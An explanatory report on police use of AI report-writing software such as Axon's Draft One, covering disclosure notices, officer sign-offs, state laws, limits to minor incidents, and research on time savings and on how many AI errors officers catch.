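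Sever relies on later reviewers to catch what officers miss. He told The Park Record that a supervisor has to check each report for completeness and accuracy before signing off on it, and that the records department also often sends reports back. Supervisors and records clerks would certainly notice a nonsense sentence about a frog, but they usually weren't at the scene, and unless they play the recording, they can't tell that a caller's "no" has become a "yes". In May 2026, Sever told KPCW (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026) that officers could now finish an hour-long report in about ten minutes, and that the AI reports he had reviewed were better than what officers used to write.

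## Signed acknowledgements and notices that AI was used

A prosecutor who knows that software drafted a report can question the officer about it or play the recording, but can't tell this from the first-person prose alone. Agencies can have a notice added to the finished report to tell readers that AI was used, and can require officers to sign an acknowledgement for each draft before they use it. Both steps take an officer a few seconds.

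### Three texts that people call disclaimers

The word "disclaimer" covers texts with different readers.

| Text | Who reads it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, which the officer signs in the software before using the draft | The officer | How carefully the officer checks, and who answers for a mistake |
| Disclosure notice in the finished report | Supervisors, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges | Whether they question the officer or play the recording |
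| Vendor's warning that the draft may be wrong | The officer | How far the officer trusts the draft |

Officers see the acknowledgement and the warning while they can still correct the draft. Most readers of the disclosure notice see it after the officer has finished, so it can improve the officer's check only if the officer expects it to lead to harder questions.

Agencies and vendors use the terms "acknowledgement" and "disclosure" inconsistently. Police in Colorado Springs use "acknowledgement" both for what the officer signs and for the notice at the top of the report. In an audit log that EFF obtained from the police in Bishop, California, the entry for an officer's signature reads "Signed for a Draft One Liability Disclosure", although people who read the report learn nothing from the signature. The word "liability" is more accurate, since the signature records the officer's responsibility.

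### What officers put their names to

The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida tells its officers to end each Draft One report with a set footer, which EFF found in a training slide. In it, the officer acknowledges that the report was "generated from a digital recording using Draft One by Axon". The officer then states that they reviewed the report, made any necessary edits and believe it matches "my recollection of the reported events". The footer ends with "I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report."

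The footer contains a notice to readers and a personal guarantee, and the guarantee is stronger. The footer doesn't include the words "artificial intelligence", so a defence lawyer who has never heard of Draft One could think it is a transcription service.

The footer's reference to recollection is another weakness. If the false sentence about earlier threats has changed how the officer remembers the call, the officer could sign in good faith even though the report contradicts the recording.

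The Colorado Springs Police Department's *Use of Specialized Axon Systems* (2025), a general order in force since February 2025, puts the notice at the beginning of the document. The notice describes Draft One as "an artificial intelligence tool", and the officer vouches for the "reported events" rather than for a recollection of them.

The order also lists what officers must do before they submit a narrative. In Draft One, they must enter the incident type and the other settings, choose the most detailed draft available, deal with every "INSERT" statement and sign the acknowledgement. Then, in Draft One or in a program such as Word, they must review the entire text for accuracy, including names, dates of birth, addresses and times, add what they saw or otherwise sensed, and make any other necessary changes.

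These steps are more demanding than the notice suggests, but they have two weaknesses. One is that an officer who edits in Word has to sign in Draft One first. According to the order, the acknowledgement states that the user has a responsibility to review the draft in detail and correct it, which an officer can truthfully sign before reading the draft. The notice states "I have reviewed the document in detail", but the software adds it automatically, whether or not the officer has done so.

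The other weakness is that officers don't have to replay their own camera footage before getting a draft from it, because personal knowledge of the event is enough. They must first listen to or watch the whole recording only if it covers something they didn't witness, such as a 911 call. An officer can therefore follow every step and still rely on memory for what a caller told them.

Another rule in the same order could help readers more. Some detectives may submit a corrected transcript of an interview in place of a written report. The evidence system automatically adds the recording's title, date, time and length, and the name of the employee who verified the transcript. A reader who doubts a line knows which recording to ask for. The order's notice for Draft One reports doesn't include those details.

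EFF obtained a picture of the settings menu used by police in Campbell, California, who had selected "Default acknowledgement", "Default Footer" and an option to use an officer's narration as input. The acknowledgement and the footer are separate entries, so an agency could presumably have officers sign for their drafts without telling readers that AI was used. Campbell does require the notice, but California exempts police reports from its public records law, so the public rarely sees it.

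### Where the notice was missing

Police in Frederick, Colorado, had the automatic notice on for a time, then turned it off. A sergeant mentioned the change in an email to Axon because the department could no longer find its AI-assisted reports by searching for the notice. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no rule requiring a notice. EFF doesn't report why either department made its choice.

In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson cites a news investigation that found a partly different pair of departments, Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the software's default notices. The accounts of Lafayette differ slightly on whether it turned off the notice or never required one, but its reports lacked one either way. At least three departments therefore seem to have omitted the notices,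 and there is no public count of the others.

A notice can also go missing without anyone changing a setting. Ferguson reports that some police chiefs whose officers used Draft One didn't know which reports AI had drafted, because officers were pasting the narrative into ordinary reports and presenting it as their own writing. Axon's logs would still record that an officer had requested a draft, but a prosecutor reading the report would have no reason to ask for them. When officers paste the narrative this way, the notice appears in the final report only if they copy it too and leave it in.

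Two states require these notices and sign-offs by law rather than leaving them to agencies. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires an AI-assisted police report to contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content, as well as the author's certification that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. Since January 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663* has required such reports to name the AI program, include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", and carry the officer's signature verifying that the facts are true and correct.

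Palm Beach County's footer would not comply with California's law because it lacks the required sentence. Neither California's law nor Utah's specifies what a court should do with a report that has no notice. Utah's law leaves discipline to the head of the agency. California's also requires agencies to keep the AI draft, which would do more than a notice to help someone find out what the officer changed.

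The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further. It would have made each agency list its software's safeguard settings on its website, including notices and planted errors, and state whether it required each one, didn't use it or let employees turn it off. Anyone could then have counted how many Utah agencies keep each safeguard on. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), records a Senate vote of 28 to 0 in favour. The House then struck the bill's enacting clause on 6 March, which killed it.

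### A drunk-driving arrest in Arizona

In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man accused of driving under the influence after learning from a notice in the police report that the arresting officer had used AI to write it (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The judge said that the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause (reasonable grounds for the arrest) (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*).

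The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026), a local news story, identifies the software as Truleo, not Draft One, and reports that the charges were dismissed. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that the man was released and that the judge did not rule out the case returning to court.

In a drunk-driving case, the grounds for arrest often include what the officer smelled and saw. A judge who reads only that AI helped write the report has reason to question every sentence in it, but can't tell whether the officer or the software wrote the ones describing those observations.

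Local prosecutors seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about their AI disclosures later that month. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the office proposed wording for the disclosures after a court commissioner found too little information about AI's role in both the drunk-driving case and a domestic violence arrest in the town of Gilbert.

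Some agencies may respond to the case by writing more informative notices, and officers who expect a judge to ask about the AI may check their drafts more carefully. But where no law requires a notice, a department could decide to leave it out, reasoning that the man would have stayed in custody if the report hadn't mentioned AI.

### Experiments with warnings

There is little research on whether such acknowledgements and notices make people read more carefully, and none of it clearly involves police officers. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a vendor's warning. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They recruited American adults online, divided them into six groups,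 and analysed answers from 603 of them. One group read the article and ChatGPT's own warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other groups read it without the warning, under the byline of either ChatGPT or a fictional human author. A control group read an unrelated article about a radio host.

Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory on a scale from 0 to 10. The misleading article shifted opinions, and the warning made no detectable difference. The researchers calculated that the results were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. The byline made no significant difference either, which is relevant to disclosure notices. People who knew that AI had written the article relied on it about as much as people who thought a person had.

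In a second experiment with 620 people, some participants first read a 301-word explanation of how AI can be biased and invent evidence. It lowered their general trust in AI, but the drop in their reliance on the misleading article wasn't statistically significant. Reliance did fall when a correction after the article said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the criticisms of the theory. Only when participants read both the explanation and the correction could the researchers not distinguish their reliance from the control group's.

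If officers respond similarly, a warning that drafts may contain errors could make them more sceptical of AI in general, but they could still leave *She told me he had threatened her before* in the report. They would need a reason to doubt that sentence in particular. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants had no recording or memory of an event, so they could hardly follow the advice to check important information. Officers can check a draft against both, and they may have to defend the report in court.

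A later experiment, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), used a police report. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

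The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they viewed the incident. The effect was especially strong among people who identified closely with the police. The published abstract does not identify the participants as officers, so the results are best read as evidence about people in general. Officers may remember an incident they attended better than participants remember a summary. They may also identify with the police more than most people do, which could make them more susceptible to false details.

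The researchers tested two safeguards: active error monitoring, in which participants reviewed the report for errors, and watching the body-camera footage. In the journal abstract, Spearing and colleagues call the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing the harm. In *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract on the same question, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) call the protection "partial". The two descriptions are compatible if the safeguards removed much of the effect but not all.

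Both safeguards in the experiment gave participants a task. A notice at the top of a report or a sentence above a signature line is only a request for a review or a claim that one has happened. The experiment therefore supports making officers look for errors or watch the footage, but provides no evidence that a signature would lead them to do either.

### Whether a signature makes people more honest

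For several years, the best-known research on signatures seemed to show that signing a form before filling it in could make people more honest. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues, 2012) described two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with an American car insurer. Customers who signed an honesty statement before reporting their mileage declared about 10% more miles than those who signed afterwards, even though higher mileage can mean higher premiums. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

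The finding didn't hold up. Kristal, Whillans, Bazerman and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran five experiments on the same idea with 4,559 people and repeated one of the original laboratory studies with another 1,235. The team, which included the original authors, found no effect. In 2021, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. For example, the recorded mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none higher, which is not how people drive. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

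The dispute was mainly about where on the form people sign, so the retraction doesn't prove that signatures are useless. More recently, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who could earn more by under-reporting income in a tax game. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear benefit. The wording of an acknowledgement may therefore matter, though nobody seems to have tested one on police officers.

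Even a good oath would address only part of the problem. The people in the tax game knew their true income and had to decide whether to lie about it. An officer who leaves a false sentence in a report usually believes it or hasn't noticed it, and can sign with a clear conscience. A signature is more likely to influence an officer who knows they skipped the review, but its effect depends on the wording. An officer who only skimmed the draft can say they "made any necessary edits" without feeling that they have lied, because they saw nothing that needed editing. It would be harder for that officer to sign a statement like "I played the recording and compared each quotation with it."

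## Rules that limit AI drafts to minor incidents

Placeholders, planted sentences and signatures are all meant to improve the officer's review of a draft. An incident limit instead stops officers from getting a draft at all for certain kinds of case. If the limit covers murder, for example, the software can't add a false sentence to a murder report, even if officers review drafts carelessly.

### How Draft One applies the limit

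An administrator can block drafts based on the incident type, charge level and arrest status that the officer enters beforehand. Axon's manual lists twelve incident types, including traffic incidents, missing persons, violent crime and sexual offences, and four charge levels: no charge, infraction, misdemeanor and felony. By default, the software blocks a draft if the officer enters a felony or an arrest, but an agency can remove either block.

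The default setting allows drafts for all twelve incident types. An officer can get a draft about a domestic dispute or even a violent crime, as long as the charge is no higher than a misdemeanor and no one was arrested. The call about the former partner would qualify.

Spitzer-Williams told Security Management that Axon chose this default because felonies and arrests are "very high-stakes", and that Draft One hadn't performed badly on them. When the product came out, Police Magazine reported that the default was also meant to let agencies gain experience on less severe reports before moving to more serious ones. Axon also said the default still covered the overwhelming majority of reports, so an agency that keeps it should lose little of the benefit.

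The block works only if the officer's entries are accurate. An officer who enters a felony and gets no draft can change the entry to a misdemeanor and try again. Axon's manual says the audit log shows when a user does this, but a supervisor has to check the log. The log also can't show which entry was correct, since the officer may have picked the wrong level by mistake the first time. The software uses these entries to write the narrative too, so an officer who understates the charge to get a draft gives the model false information.

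### Which agencies keep a limit

Stanley reported that in 2024 Axon executives said prosecutors and police agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and most agencies then live were using Draft One "on all incidents". These statements describe a small group of early customers. That August, *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) counted Oklahoma City among only "a handful" of departments experimenting with such tools. Hundreds now use Draft One, and Axon doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for how many use it on all incidents.

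The later evidence comes from individual agencies. Police officials described their rules to KVPR (2024), a California public radio station; to the COPS Office (2025), the US Justice Department's community policing office; and in Aloha State Daily's *HPD to begin using AI* (2025). EFF learned of another rule through records requests, and Colorado Springs has put its rule in a general order.

| Agency | Date | What officers may use AI drafts for | Could Draft One's settings enforce the limit? | Source |
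|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafayette, Indiana | August 2024 | Any case | There is no limit | Murphy and O'Brien |
| Fresno, California | November 2024 | Misdemeanors, with wider use planned | Yes, by charge level | KVPR |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Early 2025 | Any report | There is no limit | Security Management |
| Oklahoma City | January 2025 | Minor incidents without an arrest | Yes, by charge level and arrest | COPS Office |
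| Boulder, Colorado | January 2025 | Any case, after a start with minor incidents | There is no limit | COPS Office |
| Colorado Springs | In force since February 2025 | Reports on any type of incident, but not warrants, court orders or probable cause affidavits | No, the settings don't cover types of document | Colorado Springs Police Department |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | 2025 | Incidents without a criminal charge | Yes, by charge level | EFF |
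| Honolulu | October 2025, planned pilot | Cases without an arrest and cold cases, but no use of force | Only partly | Aloha State Daily |

Four of the eight agencies limit AI drafts to less serious incidents, and the other four don't. The eight are mostly departments that agreed to talk to journalists, so they may not be typical, and some of their rules may have changed since.

Officers in Lafayette, Fort Collins and Boulder can use Draft One on every kind of case, so those agencies must have removed Axon's default blocks. The software's settings could enforce the stricter limits in Fresno, Oklahoma City and Palm Beach County, but it is unclear from published accounts whether administrators rely on the settings or on instructions to officers. Honolulu was still comparing vendors in October 2025. If it picks Draft One, it will need a written rule for incidents involving force, because Axon's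 list has no box for them.

Colorado Springs also relies on a written rule, which bars officers from using Draft One for warrants or for probable cause affidavits, the sworn statements used to show a judge that there are grounds for an arrest. But Draft One cannot detect what kind of document an officer will paste its text into. The rule also allows an officer to have Draft One write the report on a felony arrest and then consult that report while writing the affidavit without the software. The officer could copy a false sentence from the report into the affidavit without breaking the rule.

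Even a strict rule leaves room for judgement. In Oklahoma City, a police captain summarised the limit to Murphy and O'Brien as "no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes". Their article opens with a sergeant there using Draft One to report on a nearly hour-long search, with a police dog, for suspects who had run from a car. Murphy and O'Brien don't explain how the department classified that search.

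There is less evidence for 2026. In May, Axon's manual still listed the felony and arrest blocks as on by default. A "small but growing number" of Michigan departments use AI for reports, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). The Daily Press article on Portage, one of those departments, mentions no limit on the types of incident. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardise cases and is working on a countywide policy. The Arizona drunk-driving case of November 2026 began with an arrest, so Draft One's default settings would have blocked a draft, but the trooper reportedly used Truleo.

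Axon's descriptions of Draft One's limits could confuse a city council trying to understand what it is buying. The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center's *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025) quotes Axon's website as stating that Draft One "excludes incidents where arrests took place and for felonies". These are default exclusions that an agency can change. Axon's 2025 brochure more accurately states that agencies "can restrict" use by incident type, charge level or arrest.

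### Whether minor cases are low-risk

The two arguments for a limit are that errors in minor cases do less harm and that an agency can learn from those cases before it moves to harder ones.

Ferguson and the ACLU dispute the first claim because the police report in a minor case is often the only account besides the defendant's. A serious case usually also involves witnesses and body-camera footage, so a false sentence is more likely to go uncorrected in a shoplifting report than in a murder report.

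As a hypothetical example, suppose officers use AI drafts for 1,000 minor reports and 100 serious ones, and 5% of each still contain one false statement after the officer's review. That leaves 50 false statements in the minor reports and 5 in the serious ones. If lawyers and detectives later find 10% of the false statements in the minor cases and 80% of those in the serious cases, 45 remain in the minor cases and one in the serious cases.

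The risk that a report contains a surviving error is 4.5% in a minor case and 1% in a serious one. Using AI is therefore riskier in a serious report only if a surviving error there does more than 4.5 times as much harm, which it easily could if it helped send someone to prison for years. So a limit probably excludes the drafts that are individually the most dangerous. But in this example it would prevent only one of the 46 surviving errors, and the agency would still need another way to deal with the other 45.

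Stanley accepts that the consequences could be much worse in serious cases, and he wants police to stop using AI drafts for both minor and serious ones. The ACLU's argument is a reason to check minor reports more carefully, but it doesn't support using AI drafts for felonies.

The example also assumes that the software makes errors equally often in both kinds of case, which may not be true. An information page from the Boulder Police Department warns that drafts can be poorer for serious crimes, chaotic incidents, extended interviews and scenes where several people talk at once. This is hard to reconcile with Spitzer-Williams's assurance about performance and with Boulder's decision to allow Draft One for everything. If the page is right, limiting AI drafts to minor incidents would exclude some of the least reliable drafts as well as the most consequential ones.

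But the severity of the charge is only a rough guide to how difficult a recording is for the software. Stanley cites customers who told IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, that Draft One did worse with traffic accidents, which are often minor, as well as with pursuits and long interviews. Police in Fort Collins found it didn't work well in the downtown bar district because of the noise. An agency worried about accuracy might do better to exclude noisy recordings than felonies. Draft One labels files with poor audio as "not recommended", but Axon's manual doesn't list a setting that blocks them.

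### Reports without charges, and calls that turn serious

Palm Beach County's rule is stricter than Axon's default. If nobody faces a charge, a false sentence can't lead anyone to plead guilty, which removes much of Ferguson's concern at the time the officer writes the report. The rule still allows many AI drafts. EFF discovered that the sheriff's office had found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025.

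Many of the reports dealt with mental health calls or domestic disputes, according to EFF. EFF cut its request to ten reports because of the cost, so it didn't measure what share of the 3,000 involved such calls. These are some of the calls where a wrong sentence is most likely to matter later. People in distress may also speak unclearly or talk over one another.

Palm Beach County's rule would allow an AI draft for the call about the former partner, since there was no charge. Suppose the false sentence, *She told me he had threatened her before*, stays in the report. A month later he comes back and she calls the police again. The next officer and a prosecutor deciding what to charge both read the old report and see a pattern of threats. It could be worse if she had described a threat and the software left it out, because the next officer might arrive expecting a quarrel about tools. By then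 the first officer may not remember her answer, and the agency may have deleted the recording.

A call can become serious within hours, but officers can request a draft within minutes, often before anyone has decided on a charge. If police make a felony arrest the next morning, the first officer's entries will have been correct when the software accepted them. Axon's manual describes no second check when the charge changes, so a felony case file can include an AI draft even at an agency that bans them for felonies.

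An agency could close this gap by requiring officers to compare an AI-assisted report with the recording once the incident leads to an arrest or a more serious charge. Officers would then focus the slowest kind of checking on the few reports that turn out to matter most. No agency seems to have announced such a rule.

### Expanding in stages

The best argument for these limits is that they can be the first stage of a longer trial. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that agencies start with reports where errors are less likely or less harmful, such as traffic incidents, and perhaps with a small group of officers already comfortable with the software. It also recommends that agencies assess the results and fix any problems after each stage before going further.

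This answers Ferguson's objection if the assessment compares the reports with the recordings. The agency would then look for errors in minor reports itself instead of waiting for a court to find them. An agency learns very little from a limit alone, because few people examine minor cases closely. Six months without a complaint could mean that the drafts were accurate or that nobody checked them.

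Each stage would need its own assessment, because a department that has tested drafts of calm interviews about stolen bicycles knows little about how the software handles a fight with five people shouting. Its officers may also have developed automation bias by the time they use the software on harder recordings.

The Berkeley centre proposed a more formal version for its own city, where police weren't using the technology. It advised the city council to wait for further research or to have a research institution design a pilot as part of a tiered rollout. If the council later allowed the software, the centre recommended setting measures of success and changing the policy or stopping use if the results fell short. Choosing the measures in advance matters because a department that has already paid for licences has a reason to call almost any trial a success.

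No agency is publicly known to have moved from minor to serious cases based on an assessment like this. Boulder, which began with minor incidents in January 2024, came closest. Its chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the COPS Office that after district attorneys said they were impressed with the reports, "we decided to use it for everything". Officers had since used the software for a violent domestic case and a sexual assault.

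But Redfearn didn't say that the prosecutors had compared any reports with the recordings. Boulder planned its own monthly comparisons with body-camera footage, but the department had already widened its use of the software when Redfearn described these comparisons as still to come.

Other departments seem to have expanded their use of the software mainly because of its speed and officers' impressions of it. Fresno was planning a wider rollout after more than 2,000 reports, although it hadn't formally analysed even the time saved. Fort Collins, which already allowed AI drafts for any type of report, expanded the tool from about 70 officers to all of them, ABC 17 News reported, and its technology sergeant estimated that the tool had cut writing time by nearly 70%. Neither account mentions a measured error rate.

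Oklahoma City was more cautious and limited Draft One to minor incidents without an arrest. The department had consulted the district attorneys of four counties and the local US Attorney's office. A police captain told the COPS Office that about half of them liked Draft One, while the rest wanted to see how defence lawyers would attack the reports in court. But reports on such minor incidents seldom get to court, so the city could keep its limit for years without finding out. Its prosecutors would have to rely on cases from places that had already dropped their limits.

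## How much officers change the drafts and how many errors they catch

Police departments buy Draft One mainly to save time, which is also what researchers have measured best. The time an officer spends on a report suggests how much they edited the draft, but not whether they removed its errors. An officer could rewrite half of a 400-word draft for style and still leave in a false sentence, such as *She told me he had threatened her before*. If that were the only error, correcting it would make the report accurate while changing about 2% of the words. Researchers don't yet know precisely how much officers edit or how many errors they catch.

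### A randomised trial in New Hampshire

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, led the first randomised trial of Draft One, in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write their reports as usual (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *No Man's Hand*). Those using the software first watched a 17-minute training video, which repeatedly stressed that they had to verify the narrative and remove anything false. It also taught them to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing.

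Across 755 reports, the researchers measured only the minutes between an officer opening a new report in the department's records system and sending it for review. They had registered this plan in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Before the trial, the average report took nearly 55 minutes. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who said Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams suspected this number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

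The trial found no significant difference in how long officers took to finish reports. In the main analysis, officers with Draft One finished about 30 minutes sooner on average, but the standard error was about 40 minutes, which makes the estimate nearly meaningless. A few reports had stayed open for a very long time, perhaps because an officer opened one and then left for another call. When the researchers dropped the 5% of reports that took longest, officers without Draft One averaged 47 minutes, and those with it took about three minutes longer. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about four minutes faster to about ten minutes slower. A second analysis, covering 6,084 reports over a full year, also found no significant effect.

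These results make an 82% time saving unlikely, but a saving of a few minutes is still possible. They come from one department in an unusual month, when every patrol shift got a new commander and a police shooting took up much of the final week. Draft One, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, has also changed since, and a newer model may produce drafts that need fewer corrections.

### Where the time went

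The Manchester officers' reports didn't become noticeably quicker with Draft One. If the officers had accepted their drafts unread, they should have saved about the time it takes to type a narrative, so they may have spent that time on the drafts. Thomas Brewster gave this explanation in Forbes in July 2026, in a passage that Techdirt quotes. According to Brewster, officers spent a significant amount of time removing irrelevant information, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts the software had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," said Lieutenant Matthew Barter of the Manchester police, who helped run the trial. The department stopped using Draft One the same year.

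Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience. Their deputy chief said that the time officers took to review the drafts cut into the time they saved by not writing them, EFF reported.

The lack of time savings is some evidence that officers in both cities reviewed their drafts, but it is weak evidence because the trial didn't record what officers changed. Adams and colleagues offer two other explanations. Many officers already had templates for common calls, so they may have had little typing to save. And a large part of the work is data entry, such as creating a separate record for every witness and every piece of property, which Draft One didn't shorten.

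How much we can infer from the result depends on how long officers used to spend on the narrative, which the trial didn't time separately. If typing it took 20 of the 47 minutes and accepting an AI draft unread takes two, accepting every draft unread would have saved 18 minutes per report. The trial's data suggest a saving of four minutes at most, so in that case officers must have spent at least 14 extra minutes on the average draft. But if typing the narrative took only five minutes, accepting drafts unread would have saved three, which the trial was too small to detect.

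Even if officers spent 14 extra minutes, they may not have spent them on verification. They also have to fill in the placeholders, describe what the microphone missed and put dates into the department's format, and they can do all of this without comparing any existing sentence with the recording.

Large time savings are more informative, because they limit how much checking an officer can have done. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes on average with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. An officer can read a 400-word draft carefully in eight minutes and add a few details, but can't play a 20-minute recording at normal speed. If the figures are right, officers there who check their reports on longer calls must usually rely on memory, the transcript or parts of the recording.

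Officers' impressions are a poor substitute for timings. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed officers and supervisors after the trial. Of the officers who had used the software, 48% said it saved time, although the timestamps showed no significant saving overall. Some may have become faster while others slowed down. But users and non-users of Draft One didn't differ significantly in how much they thought it improved speed or quality, so their answers may partly reflect what they expected of AI. Officers who say they always check their drafts carefully could be just as mistaken.

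Studies of other AI tools have also found smaller time savings than vendors promise, or none. In an ACLU article, Adams cites Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), who found that one tool added 18.5 minutes to the work on each incident. Adams also cites a study of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recordings of doctors' appointments. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) found that the scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and didn't reduce clinicians' after-hours work.

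AI scribes are a close parallel to Draft One, since both turn a recorded conversation into an official record that a busy professional approves. But the clinicians had chosen to use the scribes, and the study's figures cover time, not how many mistakes the clinicians caught, which is also the data missing for police. A doctor also often sees the patient again and can correct a missed error in the note, while an officer may never again speak to the person in the report.

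### Warren's 10% and Lafayette's emails

Fradella and White report that officers who piloted Draft One in Warren, Michigan, had to write "as little as 10%" of their report narratives themselves. In a 400-word report, that is about 40 words, enough to answer five placeholders briefly. Brewster described much heavier correction in Manchester.

But "as little as" describes the low end of the range, and the average could be much higher. The figure also doesn't measure how carefully officers check the drafts. If a draft is accurate and nearly complete, a conscientious officer may compare every sentence with the recording and still have only 40 words to add. The Warren figure shows only that the software wrote about nine-tenths of the words in some reports. The accuracy of those reports depended mostly on how well officers checked sentences they hadn't written.

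Forbes obtained emails from the police in Lafayette, Indiana, and those quoted so far are about Axon's Form One, although people often cite them as evidence about Draft One. Form One fills in report fields such as names and addresses, whereas Draft One writes the narrative. After seven months of testing Form One, many Lafayette officers thought it was wasting their time. "I know it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit," one of them wrote. Others complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when the footage was clear. One officer said that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon responded that Lafayette had been given early access to the tool, implying that the finished version would be better.

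The emails are good evidence that some officers notice mistakes and correct them, even when doing so annoys them. But a number plate is one of the easiest facts to check, because it sits alone in a labelled box and the officer can compare it with the car's registration. A false sentence in the middle of a narrative is harder to spot, and there may be no document to check it against. Techdirt argues that if Form One can't get names right, there is little reason to trust Draft One with a traffic stop. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the two products do different jobs, so an error rate for one can't be applied to the other.

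Axon may have better data than anyone else on what officers correct in Form One. In a technical document, Axon (2026) describes using a language model to classify why users reject Form One's suggestions. The company can then export categories, such as the type of error, without the contents of the report. Counting these would show which mistakes officers catch most often, though not which ones they accept. Axon doesn't seem to have published any totals or described an equivalent system for Draft One's narratives.

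### A knife that the suspect was not holding

The most direct test of whether officers catch errors is the Carnegie Mellon exercise, which Jon Peha describes in the Federation of American Scientists memo. The researchers gave experienced police officers prewritten reports to correct, which contained hallucinations, omissions and event swaps. Officers missed many of the problems, including some that could matter in court. One report, for example, wrongly stated that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him.

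Whether a suspect had a knife is an important detail, because a knife may justify police force that would otherwise be unlawful and may lead a prosecutor to file a more serious charge.

However, Peha doesn't give the number of officers, the number of errors or the share they missed, so "many" could mean a third of the errors or nearly all of them. The researchers don't seem to have published a fuller account. Peha also points out that the exercise took place at a university rather than in a professional setting, and that the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text.

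Two other features of the exercise make it hard to predict how officers would do on a normal shift. The officers knew they were supposed to correct the reports, which should have made them more alert than someone finishing their sixth report of the day, so the exercise may underestimate how many errors officers miss. But they were correcting prewritten reports, presumably about incidents they hadn't attended. An officer who had faced the suspect would probably remember whether he was holding a knife, so in that respect the exercise may overestimate how many errors officers miss.

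The memo also doesn't explain what the officers could compare the reports with. If they had a recording or notes, missing the knife was a failure to check. If they had only the report, they could have spotted contradictions and gaps, but they couldn't have known that the knife was false, however carefully they read.

The three kinds of error call for different checks. An officer who questions every sentence may find a hallucination, but finding an omission requires thinking of what the draft should include. In an event swap, every sentence can be true, so the officer also has to check the order of events. Suppose a driver agreed to a search and an officer then searched the car, but the draft puts the search first. An officer who checks only whether each event happened will miss the error and leave in an account of what looks like an unlawful search.

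### How accurate the finished reports seem

Another way to study officers' corrections is to look at the reports they file. If officers fix whatever the software gets wrong, filed reports that began as AI drafts should be as accurate as those written without AI.

In a newer experiment, Adams and co-authors recruited 92 police supervisors who had been approving reports for an average of about 22 years. The supervisors gave 354 ratings to 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which involved AI. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. The supervisors found no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy. Adams estimates that this difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

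If the supervisors were right, officers left errors in their reports despite the editing Brewster described. But Adams calls the measure "perceived accuracy", which isn't the same as how well a report matches the recording. A supervisor might mark a report down because it is vague or oddly worded, and could give full marks to one that contains a fluent but false sentence.

The statistical evidence is also fairly modest. The researchers compared the two sets of reports on six dimensions, and the result for accuracy had a p-value of 0.038. If AI made no difference on any dimension and the six tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one result reaching the usual 5% threshold. The AI-assisted reports scored worse on all six, but people who dislike one aspect of a report tend to mark it down on others, so these aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

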